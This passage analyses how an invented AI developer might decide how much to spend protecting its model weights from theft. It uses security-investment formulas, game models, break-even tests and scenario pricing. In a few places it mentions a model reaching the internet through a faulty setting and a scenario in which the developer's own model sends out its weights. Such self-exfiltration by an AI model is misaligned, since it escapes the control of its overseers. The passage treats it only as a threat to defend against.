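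These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true probability could be close to zero. The lack of reported thefts is also stronger evidence about some thieves than others. A criminal who stole weights would probably demand a ransom, sell them or post them online, and people would hear of it. The lack of reports is therefore moderately good evidence that criminals are not stealing frontier weights often. A foreign intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep a theft secret, so we would expect no reports whether or not it had succeeded.

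### Threats newer than the data

The claims behind the hardening result end in November 2021, Google published its login study in 2019, and Microsoft's data comes from 2022. Woods and Seymour warn that attackers change, but point out that patching and attack-surface management have been around for decades. That is a weak reason to expect the ranking to last, and it doesn't show that the old percentages still hold.

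The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from software that OpenAI was running on its own machines. A login check does little to stop a program that starts inside the network with permission. The model that reached the internet in September got out through a faulty setting, the kind of error that hardening should prevent. Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but they show a route that insurers' questionnaires from 2020 did not cover. The cap in design C would slow any transfer of the weights, including one by the developer's own model.

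More capable AI could also increase the number of attacks. Suppose ten attackers a year try to get into a site and all succeed. A new measure stops 90 per cent of attempts, which leaves one success a year. If AI then makes attacks so easy that 100 attackers try each year, ten will succeed again, although the measure still stops 90 per cent. The invented developer should therefore record the year and the type of attacker next to every effect size it borrows, and list separately its estimate of how often attackers will try.

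## Models that calculate how much to spend

Economists have built models that calculate how much a developer should spend on security from how often attackers would try, what a theft would cost and how much risk each extra dollar removes. The best-known model dates from 2002, and two papers from 2026 apply the same approach to AI. The mathematics is fairly simple, but the numbers it requires are hard to find.

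### Gordon and Loeb's formula

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that decides once how much to spend on protecting a single set of information. Without new spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. If the firm spends z, that probability falls to S(z, v). L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks, so the expected loss starts at vL. The firm chooses z to get the largest net benefit:

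[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that S falls as spending rises, that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and that enough money brings S as close to zero as the firm likes. The firm should then keep spending until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1

To get a figure out of this condition, the firm needs a formula for S. The simplest one that Gordon and Loeb use is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive security spending is. Spending 1/α halves the probability of a breach. The condition becomes αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, and the best amount to spend is:

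z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose the invented developer puts v at 0.2 over its three-year horizon and the loss from a theft at $10 billion, and treats an attempt as certain. These figures are invented too. The expected loss is $2 billion, and the best budget depends on α, measured here per million dollars:

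| α | Spending that halves the risk | Best spending z* | Chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | $2.5 billion | $0 | 20% |
| 0.001 | $1 billion | $414 million | 14% |
| 0.002 | $500 million | $500 million | 10% |
| 0.01 | $100 million | $347 million | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $131 million | 1.4% |

The budget rises and then falls as security becomes more productive. The developer does better to keep its money when security is very unproductive. When security is very productive, a small sum removes nearly all the risk, so further spending adds little.

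A budget of $414 million is best both when halving the risk costs $1 billion and when it costs about $172 million. The remaining chance of theft is 14 per cent in the first case and about 6 per cent in the second, so a board that approves $414 million still doesn't know how safe the weights will be.

If the formula were right, one reliable measurement of how much risk a design removes would be enough to work out α. Design C costs $300 million at the midpoint of its range. If it removed 23 per cent of the risk, α would be 0.001, and if it removed 75 per cent, α would be 0.01. The developer cannot tell from the existing studies of login checks and insurance claims which value is closer to the truth.

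Gordon and Loeb also use a second formula, S = v^(αz+1), under which very vulnerable information is expensive to protect. With a loss of $400,000 and an α of 0.00001 per dollar, spending pays only if the vulnerability, v, is between about 0.1 and 0.7. They give the example of a firm's plan to sell a business unit, where so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. Some research insights at an AI developer may be just as hard to protect. A firm should therefore consider how much risk the money removes, because a high initial risk is not enough to justify spending.

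### The 37 per cent limit

No budget in the table exceeds $500 million, a quarter of the expected loss. A quarter is the maximum for this formula, whatever the values of α, v and L. Gordon and Loeb also consider versions that raise αz + 1 to a higher power, which increases the maximum, but never above 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The same limit applies to their second formula. The model became popular as a practical guide. In an interview published by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2022), where he taught, Gordon recalled that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended it to small businesses.

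Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every S that meets their assumptions. Baryshnikov took up the question in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012), as did others. Ebel and Mitra give the resulting condition in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). The limit holds whenever S is log-convex in z, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

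A short argument shows why this is enough. At the best budget z*, the last dollar removes a share r of the remaining probability S. That dollar saves exactly one dollar, so r = 1/(SL). Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, which means that S is at most v × e^(−rz*). Write u for S/v, the fraction of the original risk that remains. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

z*/(vL) ≤ u × ln(1/u)

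The right-hand side is largest when u = 1/e, and there it equals 1/e.

For the invented developer, the limit is about $736 million. If the limit always held, it would rule out design D, whose estimated cost starts at $1.2 billion. But isolation may well violate the condition. A developer that pays to cut nine of its ten outside connections gains little if an attacker can use the tenth, so the money spent on cutting the last connection may reduce the risk most.

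In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed examples of this kind, in which spending b removes the risk completely and spending a smaller sum z gives S = v(1 − z/b)^k. The best budget can then reach ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss, which is 44 per cent for k = 3 and approaches 50 per cent as k falls towards 2. A small change to the curve beyond the best budget makes these examples satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions. Willemson saw no practical reason to require that the second derivative of S be continuous. Without that requirement, the best budget can approach 100 per cent of the expected loss as k falls towards 1.

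In the limiting case, the expected loss falls in a straight line as spending rises. Suppose spending design D's midpoint of $1.65 billion removed the developer's whole expected loss of $2 billion, and every dollar contributed equally. Each dollar would save about $1.21, so the developer should spend the full amount, which is 82.5 per cent of the expected loss.

Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart further from the original model. One of Hausken's curves is logistic, or S-shaped, so the first dollars do little, later ones do much more, and then the effect levels off. This would suit a shielded room, which is of little use until the last wall is in place. With such a curve, a small change in vulnerability can make the best budget jump from zero to a large sum.

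The assumption of diminishing returns therefore matters, and it may hold only in some cases. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a model in which diminishing returns result from how defences interact, rather than being assumed separately. Returns diminish when defences conflict, so that having one makes another more expensive. When defences complement each other, as locked rooms and vetted staff probably do, there is less reason to expect diminishing returns.

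Gordon and Loeb also assume a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about the average outcome and so is indifferent between a safe $50,000 and an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000. They consider this assumption unrealistic for catastrophic losses, and they exclude the protection of national assets. A developer whose model weights could harm national security if stolen is close to the case they exclude, and risk aversion would raise its best budget.

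They also assume that the firm can spend any amount, with no fixed costs. The invented developer can buy design C for about $300 million or design D for about $1.65 billion, but $500 million does not buy a design in between. Under their two formulas, if spending is still worthwhile, a fixed cost F raises the best budget as a share of the expected loss by F/(vL). A fixed cost of $100 million would therefore raise the developer's best budget by 5% of its expected loss.

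### More capable AI and its need for defence

Gordon and Loeb take a company's initial vulnerability as given. Deploying AI agents changes that vulnerability, because each agent with access to internal systems gives an intruder another way in. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it.

Let a stand for the amount of AI deployed, d for spending on defence, θ for the capability of the AI and λ for the severity of a breach. Choi sets the probability of a breach at a/(a + d) and the damage at λaθ. The firm minimises the sum of its defence spending and its expected damage. If λθ is above 1, the best defence is:

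d = a(√(λθ) − 1)

Defence per unit deployed therefore rises with capability, because the firm has more to lose. With λ = 2, raising θ from 2 to 8 increases defence per unit from 1 to 3, which cuts the probability of a breach from a half to a quarter. Expected damage per unit still doubles, because each breach is four times as harmful.

A more capable model also brings the firm larger gains, which it has to weigh against the extra security burden. Choi finds that for λ above 1, the best amount of deployment falls as capability θ rises, until θ = λ, and then increases. In a numerical example labelled healthcare, with λ = 2, deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then recovers to 1.34 at a capability of 4. In the retail example, with λ = 0.71, deployment rises throughout.

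Choi proves this "deployment paradox" for firms that give more capable AI more access and authority. Choi assumes this link between capability and access, and presents the assumption as a limit on the model's scope. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 74 per cent of organisations give AI agents more privileges than necessary, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't show that more capable agents get more access than weaker ones. If the firm gives an agent only the access each task requires, greater capability need not make a breach worse and the paradox disappears. The values of λ come from average breach costs by industry, scaled so that the overall average is 1. They rank the industries but don't show where any real company falls on the curve.

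The distinction between d and λ is the most useful part for a developer. More monitoring raises d, while dividing the network into separate parts lowers λ because an intruder can then reach less of it. Design C's weight enclave seems mainly to lower λ. Choi concludes from this distinction that a rule requiring companies to spend more on security could raise d and leave λ unchanged.

In this model, a developer and a government can agree on every technical fact and still want different budgets if the government also counts harm to outsiders. If outsiders suffer half as much damage as the firm, a planner who controls both defence and deployment would replace λ with 1.5λ. In Choi's industrial example, with λ = 1.14 and θ = 2, the optimal defence per unit then rises from 0.51 to 0.85, and the optimal deployment falls from 1.98 to 1.30.

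### Attackers who respond to the defence

Choi's attacker does not choose targets or decide how hard to try. Ebel and Mitra had already used a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. In their game, the defender chooses its protection, and the attacker then decides how much effort an attack is worth. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) apply this kind of game to AI systems and let the defender spend on two activities.

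The first activity is discovery, such as automated tests and human red teams that look for weaknesses. The attacker is searching for the same weakness, and whichever side finds it first wins. The second is repair, which ends a break-in after it has begun. A faster search by the defender makes a break-in less likely, while faster repair makes it shorter and so less rewarding. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker gives up if:

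discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value to the attacker × search speed / cost of searching

In the paper's illustrative case, the right-hand side is 4 and the defender's two rates are both 1, so the attacker breaks in with a probability of 50 per cent. If the defender doubles one rate, the probability falls to about 29 per cent, and if it doubles both, the attacker stops trying.

An improvement can also provoke more attacks. If the discovery rate rises from 0.25 to 1 in this example, the attacker increases its effort from 0.75 to 1 to keep up, but the probability of a break-in falls from 75 to 50 per cent. More attempts after an upgrade therefore don't show that the upgrade has failed.

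Deterring the attacker may cost more than the break-ins would. The next table applies Majumdar and Chavan's formula to a range of values to the attacker. The repair rate is fixed at 1, the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that a break-in lasts, and each additional unit of discovery costs 1. All units are arbitrary.

| Value to the attacker | Best new spending | Chance of a break-in | Outcome |
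|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | Existing defences deter the attacker |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | New spending deters the attacker |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | New spending deters the attacker |
| 8 | 1 | 50% | New spending only reduces the risk |
| 16 | 0 | 75% | New spending is not worthwhile |

As the target becomes more attractive, the defender should first spend more, then less, and eventually nothing. This result is uncomfortable for a developer whose weights a state badly wants, but it depends on whose loss the defender counts. If the target is worth 8 to the attacker, raising the defender's loss from 8 to 16 increases the best new spending from 1 to 7, and the attacker gives up. If the extra loss falls on the public, a developer that counts only its own loss would accept a 50 per cent chance of a break-in that a government would pay to prevent.

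These results assume that the attacker weighs money and effort rationally, has only one way in, and knows how good the defences are, although developers keep many details of their security secret. The model also leaves out what the attacker does after being deterred. A real intelligence service that gives up on the network may try to bribe a technician instead.

Majumdar and Chavan's most doubtful assumption for theft of weights is that harm is proportional to how long a break-in lasts. This is reasonable for an intruder who misuses a running system, but once a thief has a full copy of the weights, no repair can get it back. Copying takes about 27 minutes in designs A and B but about 185 days in design C, which gives staff time to remove the intruder before the copy is complete. If they took 30 days on average to find and remove an intruder, with the same chance of success every day, as in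 the model, only about 0.2 per cent of intruders would last 185 days. If the average were 180 days, about 36 per cent would. The second average may be more realistic for a state's best operators, who are good at hiding and could become harder to find as they learn the network.

Majumdar and Chavan also prove that continued testing can eventually remove every weakness if the number of weaknesses is finite, each has at least some fixed chance of being found in every round, every repair works, and no later update undoes a repair. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to fix them all with 95 per cent probability. AI systems keep gaining new functions, though, and if the list of possible attacks grows without limit, the defender may eventually fix each weakness but always have others still open.

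Majumdar and Chavan checked their formulas by simulation and got close agreement. For example, the simulation gave a 49.8 per cent chance of a break-in where the formula gives 50. The simulation draws its random times from the same assumptions as the formulas, so it confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real attackers. They state that their numbers are illustrative and not based on attack data.

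### Directions, inputs and budgets

Changing the formula does not change the direction of some effects. Gordon and Loeb prove that, for every S that meets their assumptions, a larger loss raises the best budget whenever any spending is worthwhile. If the invented developer raises its estimated loss from $10 billion to $20 billion, its best budget rises from $347 million to $532 million at α = 0.01, and from nothing to $662 million at α = 0.0004. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, faster discovery or repair never makes a break-in more likely.

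Other inputs can raise or lower the best budget, depending on their starting value. Doubling α from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the developer's best budget from $414 million to $500 million, but doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the budget from $347 million to $266 million. A consultant who argues that better technology justifies a larger or smaller budget has to state the developer's current α. Spending also rises and then falls as the target becomes more valuable to the attacker. The developer should therefore be wary of any rule that ties its budget to one of these quantities alone.

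The models also show which inputs deserve attention. In the Gordon–Loeb formula used for the table, v and L matter only through their product, so two executives who disagree about both can still agree on the expected loss. They must still estimate how much risk the money removes. Choi's model adds how much access the developer gives its own AI agents, and Majumdar and Chavan's adds the speed of repair and how much an attack costs the attacker.

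A developer can use the formulas to check whether a proposal is consistent. Suppose the security team claims that design C would remove 75 per cent of the risk for $300 million, and cites Gordon and Loeb's formula to support a budget of $500 million. With the invented developer's expected loss, the first claim implies an α of 0.01 and a best budget of $347 million, so the team must give up one of its claims or use a different formula. The check cannot show that either figure is right. The developer has no basis for adopting any amount in the table as its budget without a measured α and evidence for the shape of S.

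## Benefit ranges, stated assumptions and break-even points

The invented developer has no measured α, but it can still estimate what design C is worth by multiplying the baseline probability of theft by C's risk reduction and by the loss from a theft. An adviser could give the board a single figure even though the developer knows none of the three well. The economist Charles Manski has criticised this kind of practice since the 1990s.

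### Narrow answers and credible ones

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. An analyst can always narrow a conclusion by making stronger assumptions, but the conclusion then becomes less credible because any of the added assumptions may be false. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

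Suppose a survey asks 1,000 companies whether anyone broke into their networks last year (the numbers are invented). Of these, 600 monitor their networks well enough to know, and 60 of the 600 found an intruder. The other 400 cannot tell. The share of all 1,000 companies that had an intruder depends on what the analyst assumes about those 400:

| Assumed risk of the 400 companies | Share of all companies with an intruder |
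|---|---|
| No assumption | 6–46% |
| Between one and three times the risk of the 600 | 10–18% |
| The same risk as the 600 | 10% |

The data alone support only the range from 6 to 46 per cent. To get exactly 10 per cent, the analyst has to assume that companies with poor monitoring suffer no more intrusions than companies with good monitoring, which is hard to believe. A survey of 10,000 companies would not narrow that range if 40 per cent of them still couldn't tell whether they had suffered an intrusion, but better monitoring would. Manski finds that gaps of this kind often limit conclusions more than small samples do.

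His list of bad practices includes "wishful extrapolation", which in AI security could mean applying a figure from insurance claims to attacks by a foreign intelligence service. It also includes "dueling certitudes", or contradictory predictions from different assumptions, such as when one executive promises a return of 500 per cent and another predicts minus 80.

People who commission forecasts often ask for a single number. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him in 1988 that a client needs a point estimate, not a bound. In 2017 the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that a health bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests that the office publish a low and a high figure for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th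 percentiles. He finds little evidence that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He has somewhat more sympathy for the argument that a single figure saves effort, but notes that a figure that isn't credible can lead to worse decisions. A board can still use a range to make a single decision.

### The assumption register

The developer can make its own assumptions visible in an assumption register, which lists every input with its source, its range and what would change it. These are five rows from the invented developer's register:

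| Input | Range | Source type | Effect on the result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability of theft over three years | 2–60% | Expert judgement | Benefit varies 30-fold | A confirmed theft from another developer, or a government briefing on attempts |
| Risk reduction from C | 30–60% | Expert judgement, informed by the calculated copying time | Benefit varies twofold | An exercise that measures how quickly staff find an intruder |
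| Loss from a theft | $1–50 billion | Forecasts of lost profit, guesses about harm to others | Benefit varies 50-fold | A decision about whose loss to count |
| Incremental cost of C | $200–400 million | Part quotes, part guesses | Break-even point varies twofold | Contractors' offers based on finished drawings |
| Slowdown of the site's work under C | 0% | Assumption without evidence | Each 1% adds $255 million to the cost | A trial with one research team |

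The ranges for probability, risk reduction and loss run from the lowest to the highest value that at least one of the developer's advisers would defend, so the true values could fall outside them. The cost range runs from the reasonably optimistic total in the earlier estimate to the reasonably pessimistic one.

The fourth column shows where more work would help. If the developer negotiated a fixed price for C, almost all the uncertainty about its value would remain, because the probability and the loss vary far more than the price does. The slowdown has no range because the cost estimate assumed it is zero.

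### Multiplying the ranges

The widest possible range for C's benefit comes from multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones:

0.02 × 0.30 × $1 billion = $6 million

0.60 × 0.60 × $50 billion = $18 billion

The high figure is 3,000 times the low one. This calculation allows any value of one input to occur with any value of another, which may be too generous. A 60 per cent chance of theft probably means that a capable state is trying hard, and such an attacker would also be better at getting round the enclave. C would then remove a smaller share of the risk. Suppose it removes 60 per cent when the baseline probability is 2 per cent, but only 30 per cent when the baseline is 60:

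0.02 × 0.60 × $1 billion = $12 million

0.60 × 0.30 × $50 billion = $9 billion

The high figure is now 750 times the low one. The range is four times narrower because the developer added an assumption about how risk reduction depends on the threat, without any new data. Manski's law therefore applies, and the assumption needs its own row in the register.

The probability and the loss may also depend on each other. A more capable model attracts more determined thieves and does more damage once stolen, so a high probability would tend to come with a high loss. In that case $12 million and $9 billion are both realistic figures, the first for a weak model that few people want and the second for a powerful one that a state badly wants. The developer may not know which it will have in three years.

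### What midpoints and simulations hide

An analyst who wants one number might take the midpoint of each range:

0.31 × 0.45 × $25.5 billion ≈ $3.6 billion

That benefit is 12 times the $300 million cost of C, so the purchase looks clearly worthwhile. Another analyst might object that ranges this wide call for a geometric midpoint, the value that exceeds the low end by the same factor as the high end exceeds it. These midpoints are about 11 per cent, 42 per cent and $7.1 billion, which give a benefit of only $329 million. Both analysts used a reasonable definition of "middle", but their estimates differ by a factor of almost 11.

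A Monte Carlo simulation, the method federal auditors used for the cost of drones, tries thousands of combinations of values, but the analyst still has to choose how the computer draws them. It could draw evenly across each range, so that a loss between $40 billion and $41 billion is as likely as one between $1 billion and $2 billion. It could instead draw evenly across multiples, so that a loss between $10 billion and $20 billion is as likely as one between $1 billion and $2 billion.

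| Method of drawing | Average benefit | Share of runs in which C repays $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across values | $3.6 billion | 94% |
| Evenly across multiples | $0.9 billion | 52% |

The developer has no evidence for either sampling method. If the simulation samples evenly across values, about nine-tenths of the runs fall between $250 million and $10 billion. This result follows from the sampling method, which puts the loss above $10 billion in 82 per cent of the runs, but a board could easily read it as a finding that a very small benefit is unlikely. A simulation is still useful if the analyst runs it with several sampling methods, includes the dependence between inputs, and prints the $6 million and $18 billion figures next to the results.

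### The break-even point

The developer can ask how well a design would have to work to repay its cost, instead of how much it is worth. A published case shows the advantage. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Investment with FAIR-ROSI* (He, Xin and Luo, 2025) calculates the return for a hypothetical online retailer that spends $1.95 million a year on security and sees its yearly losses fall from $5.36 million to $2.65 million. It combines figures from an IBM report on data breaches with estimates from three practitioners, and gets a return of 1.39.

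The retailer's saving of $2.71 million is an input to the case, so the return is no more reliable than that figure. Luo and colleagues treat any return above zero as favourable, but their formula divides the saving by the cost without subtracting the cost from the saving. A project that cost $1.95 million and saved $1 million would score 0.51 and still lose money. With the cost subtracted, the retailer's return is 39 per cent. The break-even calculation needs fewer assumptions. The measures repay their cost if they cut losses by at least 36 per cent ($1.95 million ÷ $5.36 million). A reader who doubts the assumed cut of 51 per cent can still judge whether 36 per cent is plausible.

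For design C, with a cost of $300 million and a loss of $10 billion, the sum is:

$300 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.03

To break even, C must cut the probability of theft over three years by 3 percentage points, for example from 20 per cent to 17 per cent, a relative reduction of 15 per cent. Over the full ranges of cost and loss, the required cut runs from 0.4 points ($200 million ÷ $50 billion) to 40 points ($400 million ÷ $1 billion).

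This range is wide too, but the developer can now see what it would have to believe. The next table keeps the cost at $300 million and shows how likely theft must be under current practice for C to repay its cost:

| Loss from a theft | Cut needed | Baseline needed if C removes 60% | Baseline needed if C removes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30 points | 50% | 100% |
| $10 billion | 3 points | 5% | 10% |
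| $25 billion | 1.2 points | 2% | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.6 points | 1% | 2% |

If a theft would cost $50 billion, C repays its cost everywhere in the developer's ranges, so the dispute about the probability doesn't matter. If a theft would cost $1 billion and C works less well against stronger attackers, C never repays its cost, because it could cut the probability of theft by at most 18 percentage points. For losses in between, whether C repays its cost depends on the threat. At $10 billion, the executives only have to agree whether the probability is above or below roughly 5 to 10 per cent, not exactly where it falls between 2 and 60 per cent.

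The break-even point depends on the cost estimate. If C slowed the site's work by 1 per cent, its cost would rise to $555 million, and at a $10 billion loss it would have to cut the probability of theft by about 5.6 percentage points. The developer should also calculate the break-even point for each step from one design to the next. Design D costs $1.35 billion more than C at the midpoints, so at a $10 billion loss it must cut the probability by a further 13.5 points to break even. If C leaves a 10 per cent chance of theft, even perfect isolation wouldn't recover the extra cost.

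### Break-even tests of counter-terrorism spending

The best-known use of this method in security concerns terrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that yearly US spending on domestic counter-terrorism rose by about $75 billion in the decade or so after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They ask how many attacks a year would have to occur without any security for this increase to pay for itself. The answers below assume that the extra spending removes 50 per cent of the risk:

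| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every four years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was probably too large, because the required number of attacks is implausibly high. They find the FBI's $3 billion easier to justify. If the bureau removes 90 per cent of the risk, it repays its budget by preventing one attack on the scale of 9/11 every 60 years.

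Their assumptions are generous to the security agencies. They suppose that older measures and an alert public already remove 45 per cent of the risk, so the new spending has to remove 50 of the remaining 55 points. That is a 91 per cent reduction when measured, as this developer does, against the risk before the new investment. They also leave out nearly $50 billion in costs such as time spent in airport queues.

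The break-even point depends less on the exact risk reduction than on the size of the attack. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), by the same pair, puts it at 1,667 attacks a year, each costing $100 million. The 2014 table puts it at 1,500 because the risk reduction is 50 per cent instead of 45. Replacing the Boston bombing with a nuclear bomb lowers the number by a factor of 10,000. Someone who thinks a nuclear attack fairly likely could therefore accept every calculation in the table and still reject the conclusion.

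Mueller and Stewart can at least compare their requirement with a record of past cases. They count 54 known Islamist plots or attacks in the United States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 people killed. One objection is that the authorities may have stopped large plots in secret. Mueller and Stewart reply that police forces usually publicise their successes, and that a Washington Post reporter who asked officials for examples received none. Another objection is that security deters plotters, to which they reply that a determined terrorist could easily find another target.

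These replies don't apply well to the theft of model weights, because successful thefts may stay secret and a spy who wants the best model has only a few companies to choose from. A developer can do the break-even calculation as well for weights as for bombs, but has much less to compare the result with.

Critics have also questioned whether these calculations compare the right options. Opinio Juris' *Counter-terrorism and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2009), a blog post that predates these tables, describes a deeper disagreement about whether a country can go on the offensive against terrorists or can only guard places such as airports. A break-even figure for guards cannot settle that disagreement. In AI security, a government has options that a developer lacks, such as threatening to retaliate against the thief's country, and the developer's table omits them.

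CREATE's *Benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism* presents a more detailed method from a research centre at the University of Southern California. It counts three effects separately: attackers who give up, attacks that fail and attacks that do less damage. Its developers applied it to the protection of airliners against shoulder-fired missiles. For design C, this would make the risk reduction easier to discuss. If the enclave put off a third of attackers and stopped 40 per cent of the rest, it would remove 60 per cent of the risk:

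1 − (2/3 × 0.60) = 0.60

An adviser who accepts the 40 per cent but doubts that a state would give up can replace only the figure for deterrence.

### Break-even analysis in US regulation

US agencies must compare the costs and benefits of major rules, and they face the same shortage of evidence. Belcore and Ellig (2008), in *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, reviewed thirteen Department of Homeland Security rules that cost at least $4 billion a year in total, and found most of the analyses "seriously incomplete". The problem extends beyond security. *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, cites a 2025 White House report on 30 major rules reviewed in fiscal year 2023, 36.7 per cent of which did not quantify either costs or benefits.

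The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for such cases. In *The Limits of Quantification*, he advises agencies to look first for a lower or upper bound on the benefit, and for comparable cases where someone has already set a value. If they find neither, they should say what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs. He calls this "conditional justification". A statement for design C might be: "C is justified if a theft would cost at least $10 billion, the chance of one under current practice is at least 10 per cent, and C removes at least 30 per cent of that chance."

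Such a statement is easy to check later. If a government briefing convinces the board that the chance is nearer 2 per cent, everyone can see that the justification no longer holds.

The law professor Daniel Farber, in *Breaking Bad?*, replies that break-even analysis is "no panacea" and may not make decisions more rational, especially in hard cases. The invented developer's numbers support him to some extent. A required cut of 0.4 to 40 points is too wide a range to settle the decision, and an executive who favours C can still quote only the figure for a $50 billion loss. The method helps when the required cut is clearly above or below anything plausible. Otherwise it identifies the belief that divides the board, which is useful but doesn't settle who is right.

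The GW centre cites the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who argue that leaving benefits unquantified may lead to both too little and too much regulation, because an agency can approve a costly rule by appealing to benefits of unknown size. Publishing a break-even point makes that appeal harder, since the agency has to state how large the unknown benefit must be to match the rule's cost.

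### The developer's loss and society's loss

Much of the range from $1 billion to $50 billion comes from a disagreement about whose losses to count. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost profit and everyone else $18 billion, for instance through attacks the thief carries out with the model. Suppose also that C would cut the probability of theft by 5 percentage points.

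| Whose loss | Loss | Value of a 5-point cut | Cut needed to repay C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $2 billion | $100 million | 15 points |
| Society's, including the developer's | $20 billion | $1 billion | 1.5 points |

A developer that counts only its own loss would not pay $300 million for C, although C would be worth more than three times that to society. A $200 million subsidy or a legal requirement could lead the developer to adopt C.

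Nevo argues that AI companies underinvest in security because they bear only a fraction of the potential harm. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Nevo adds that a company that is alone in spending heavily on security falls behind its competitors. As evidence, he points to the companies' own commitments. Google DeepMind, for example, planned at the time to apply only SL2 protections to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. These commitments suggest underinvestment but don't measure spending, since a company may do more than it publicly commits to.

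The argument also implies only that companies will tend to spend less than society would want. It doesn't show that any given company should buy C. If the developer's own loss were $20 billion, it would buy C out of self-interest and need no subsidy. Some private losses also aren't losses to society. When a thief uses stolen weights to sell a cheaper service, the developer loses profit, but part of that profit goes to customers as lower prices. A government therefore has to remove these transfers, and decide whether gains to foreign customers count, before it adds its own estimate of harm to the developer's. The register should list the two parties' losses in separate rows.

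### Asking experts and pricing scenarios

The developer will have to ask experts to estimate the probability of theft. In a group discussion, a confident senior official may pull the others towards one number, so the organiser should collect written estimates and reasons beforehand. The organiser can also include questions with known answers, such as how long past intruders stayed undetected at other companies, to find out whose ranges are too narrow.

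Averaging experts' answers can lose useful information. If one expert puts the probability at 2 per cent and another at 60, the average is 31 per cent, which neither believes. The organiser can instead ask both whether the probability exceeds the break-even point of 5 per cent, and then why they disagree. They may differ on a single question, such as whether a particular state already has an agent on the staff.

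Experts also need to know exactly what they are estimating. "Theft of the weights" could mean that a criminal has a damaged copy, or that a state has a working model and the computing power to run it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure based on US terrorism insurance, in which insurers have to estimate their losses from detailed scenarios of hypothetical attacks. One scenario specifies a car bomb at a street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a south-westerly wind.

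Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write such stories about AI and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and the loss for each. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story. The procedure should stop analysts from assuming that the worst past event is the worst possible one. An estimate based only on the public record of weight theft, for example, would put the expected loss at zero.

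They recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, and including in each story the points at which someone could have prevented the harm. That detail would let the underwriters price a story twice, once under design A and once under design C. The figures here are again invented for the sum:

| Story | Probability under A | Probability under C | Loss | Benefit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
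| An intruder copies the weights over the network | 3% | 1% | $2 billion | $40 million |
| The developer's own model sends the weights out | 1% | 0.6% | $10 billion | $40 million |
| A technician carries out a drive for a foreign state | 0.2% | 0.2% | $50 billion | $0 |

The three stories have an expected loss of $260 million under design A, and design C removes $80 million of it. On this evidence, C would not recover its $300 million cost, although further stories could change that. The table also shows that a better rule about drives might be worth up to $100 million, which a single estimate for "theft" would have hidden.

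One weakness of the procedure is that people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the story less likely, because more things have to go as described. Independent underwriters may resist this better than the writers, but they have no claims history for AI theft to check their estimates against. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model in which the procedure gives better estimates than observed history alone. However, the model assumes that the underwriters can produce reasonable numbers, which is the step most in doubt.

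### Losses without a credible upper limit

Their model also assumes that the average loss per catastrophe is finite, which may not hold if very large losses don't become rare quickly enough. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing for as long as the analyst extends the list. If each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely, the possibilities add $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and the least likely event on the list contributes most.

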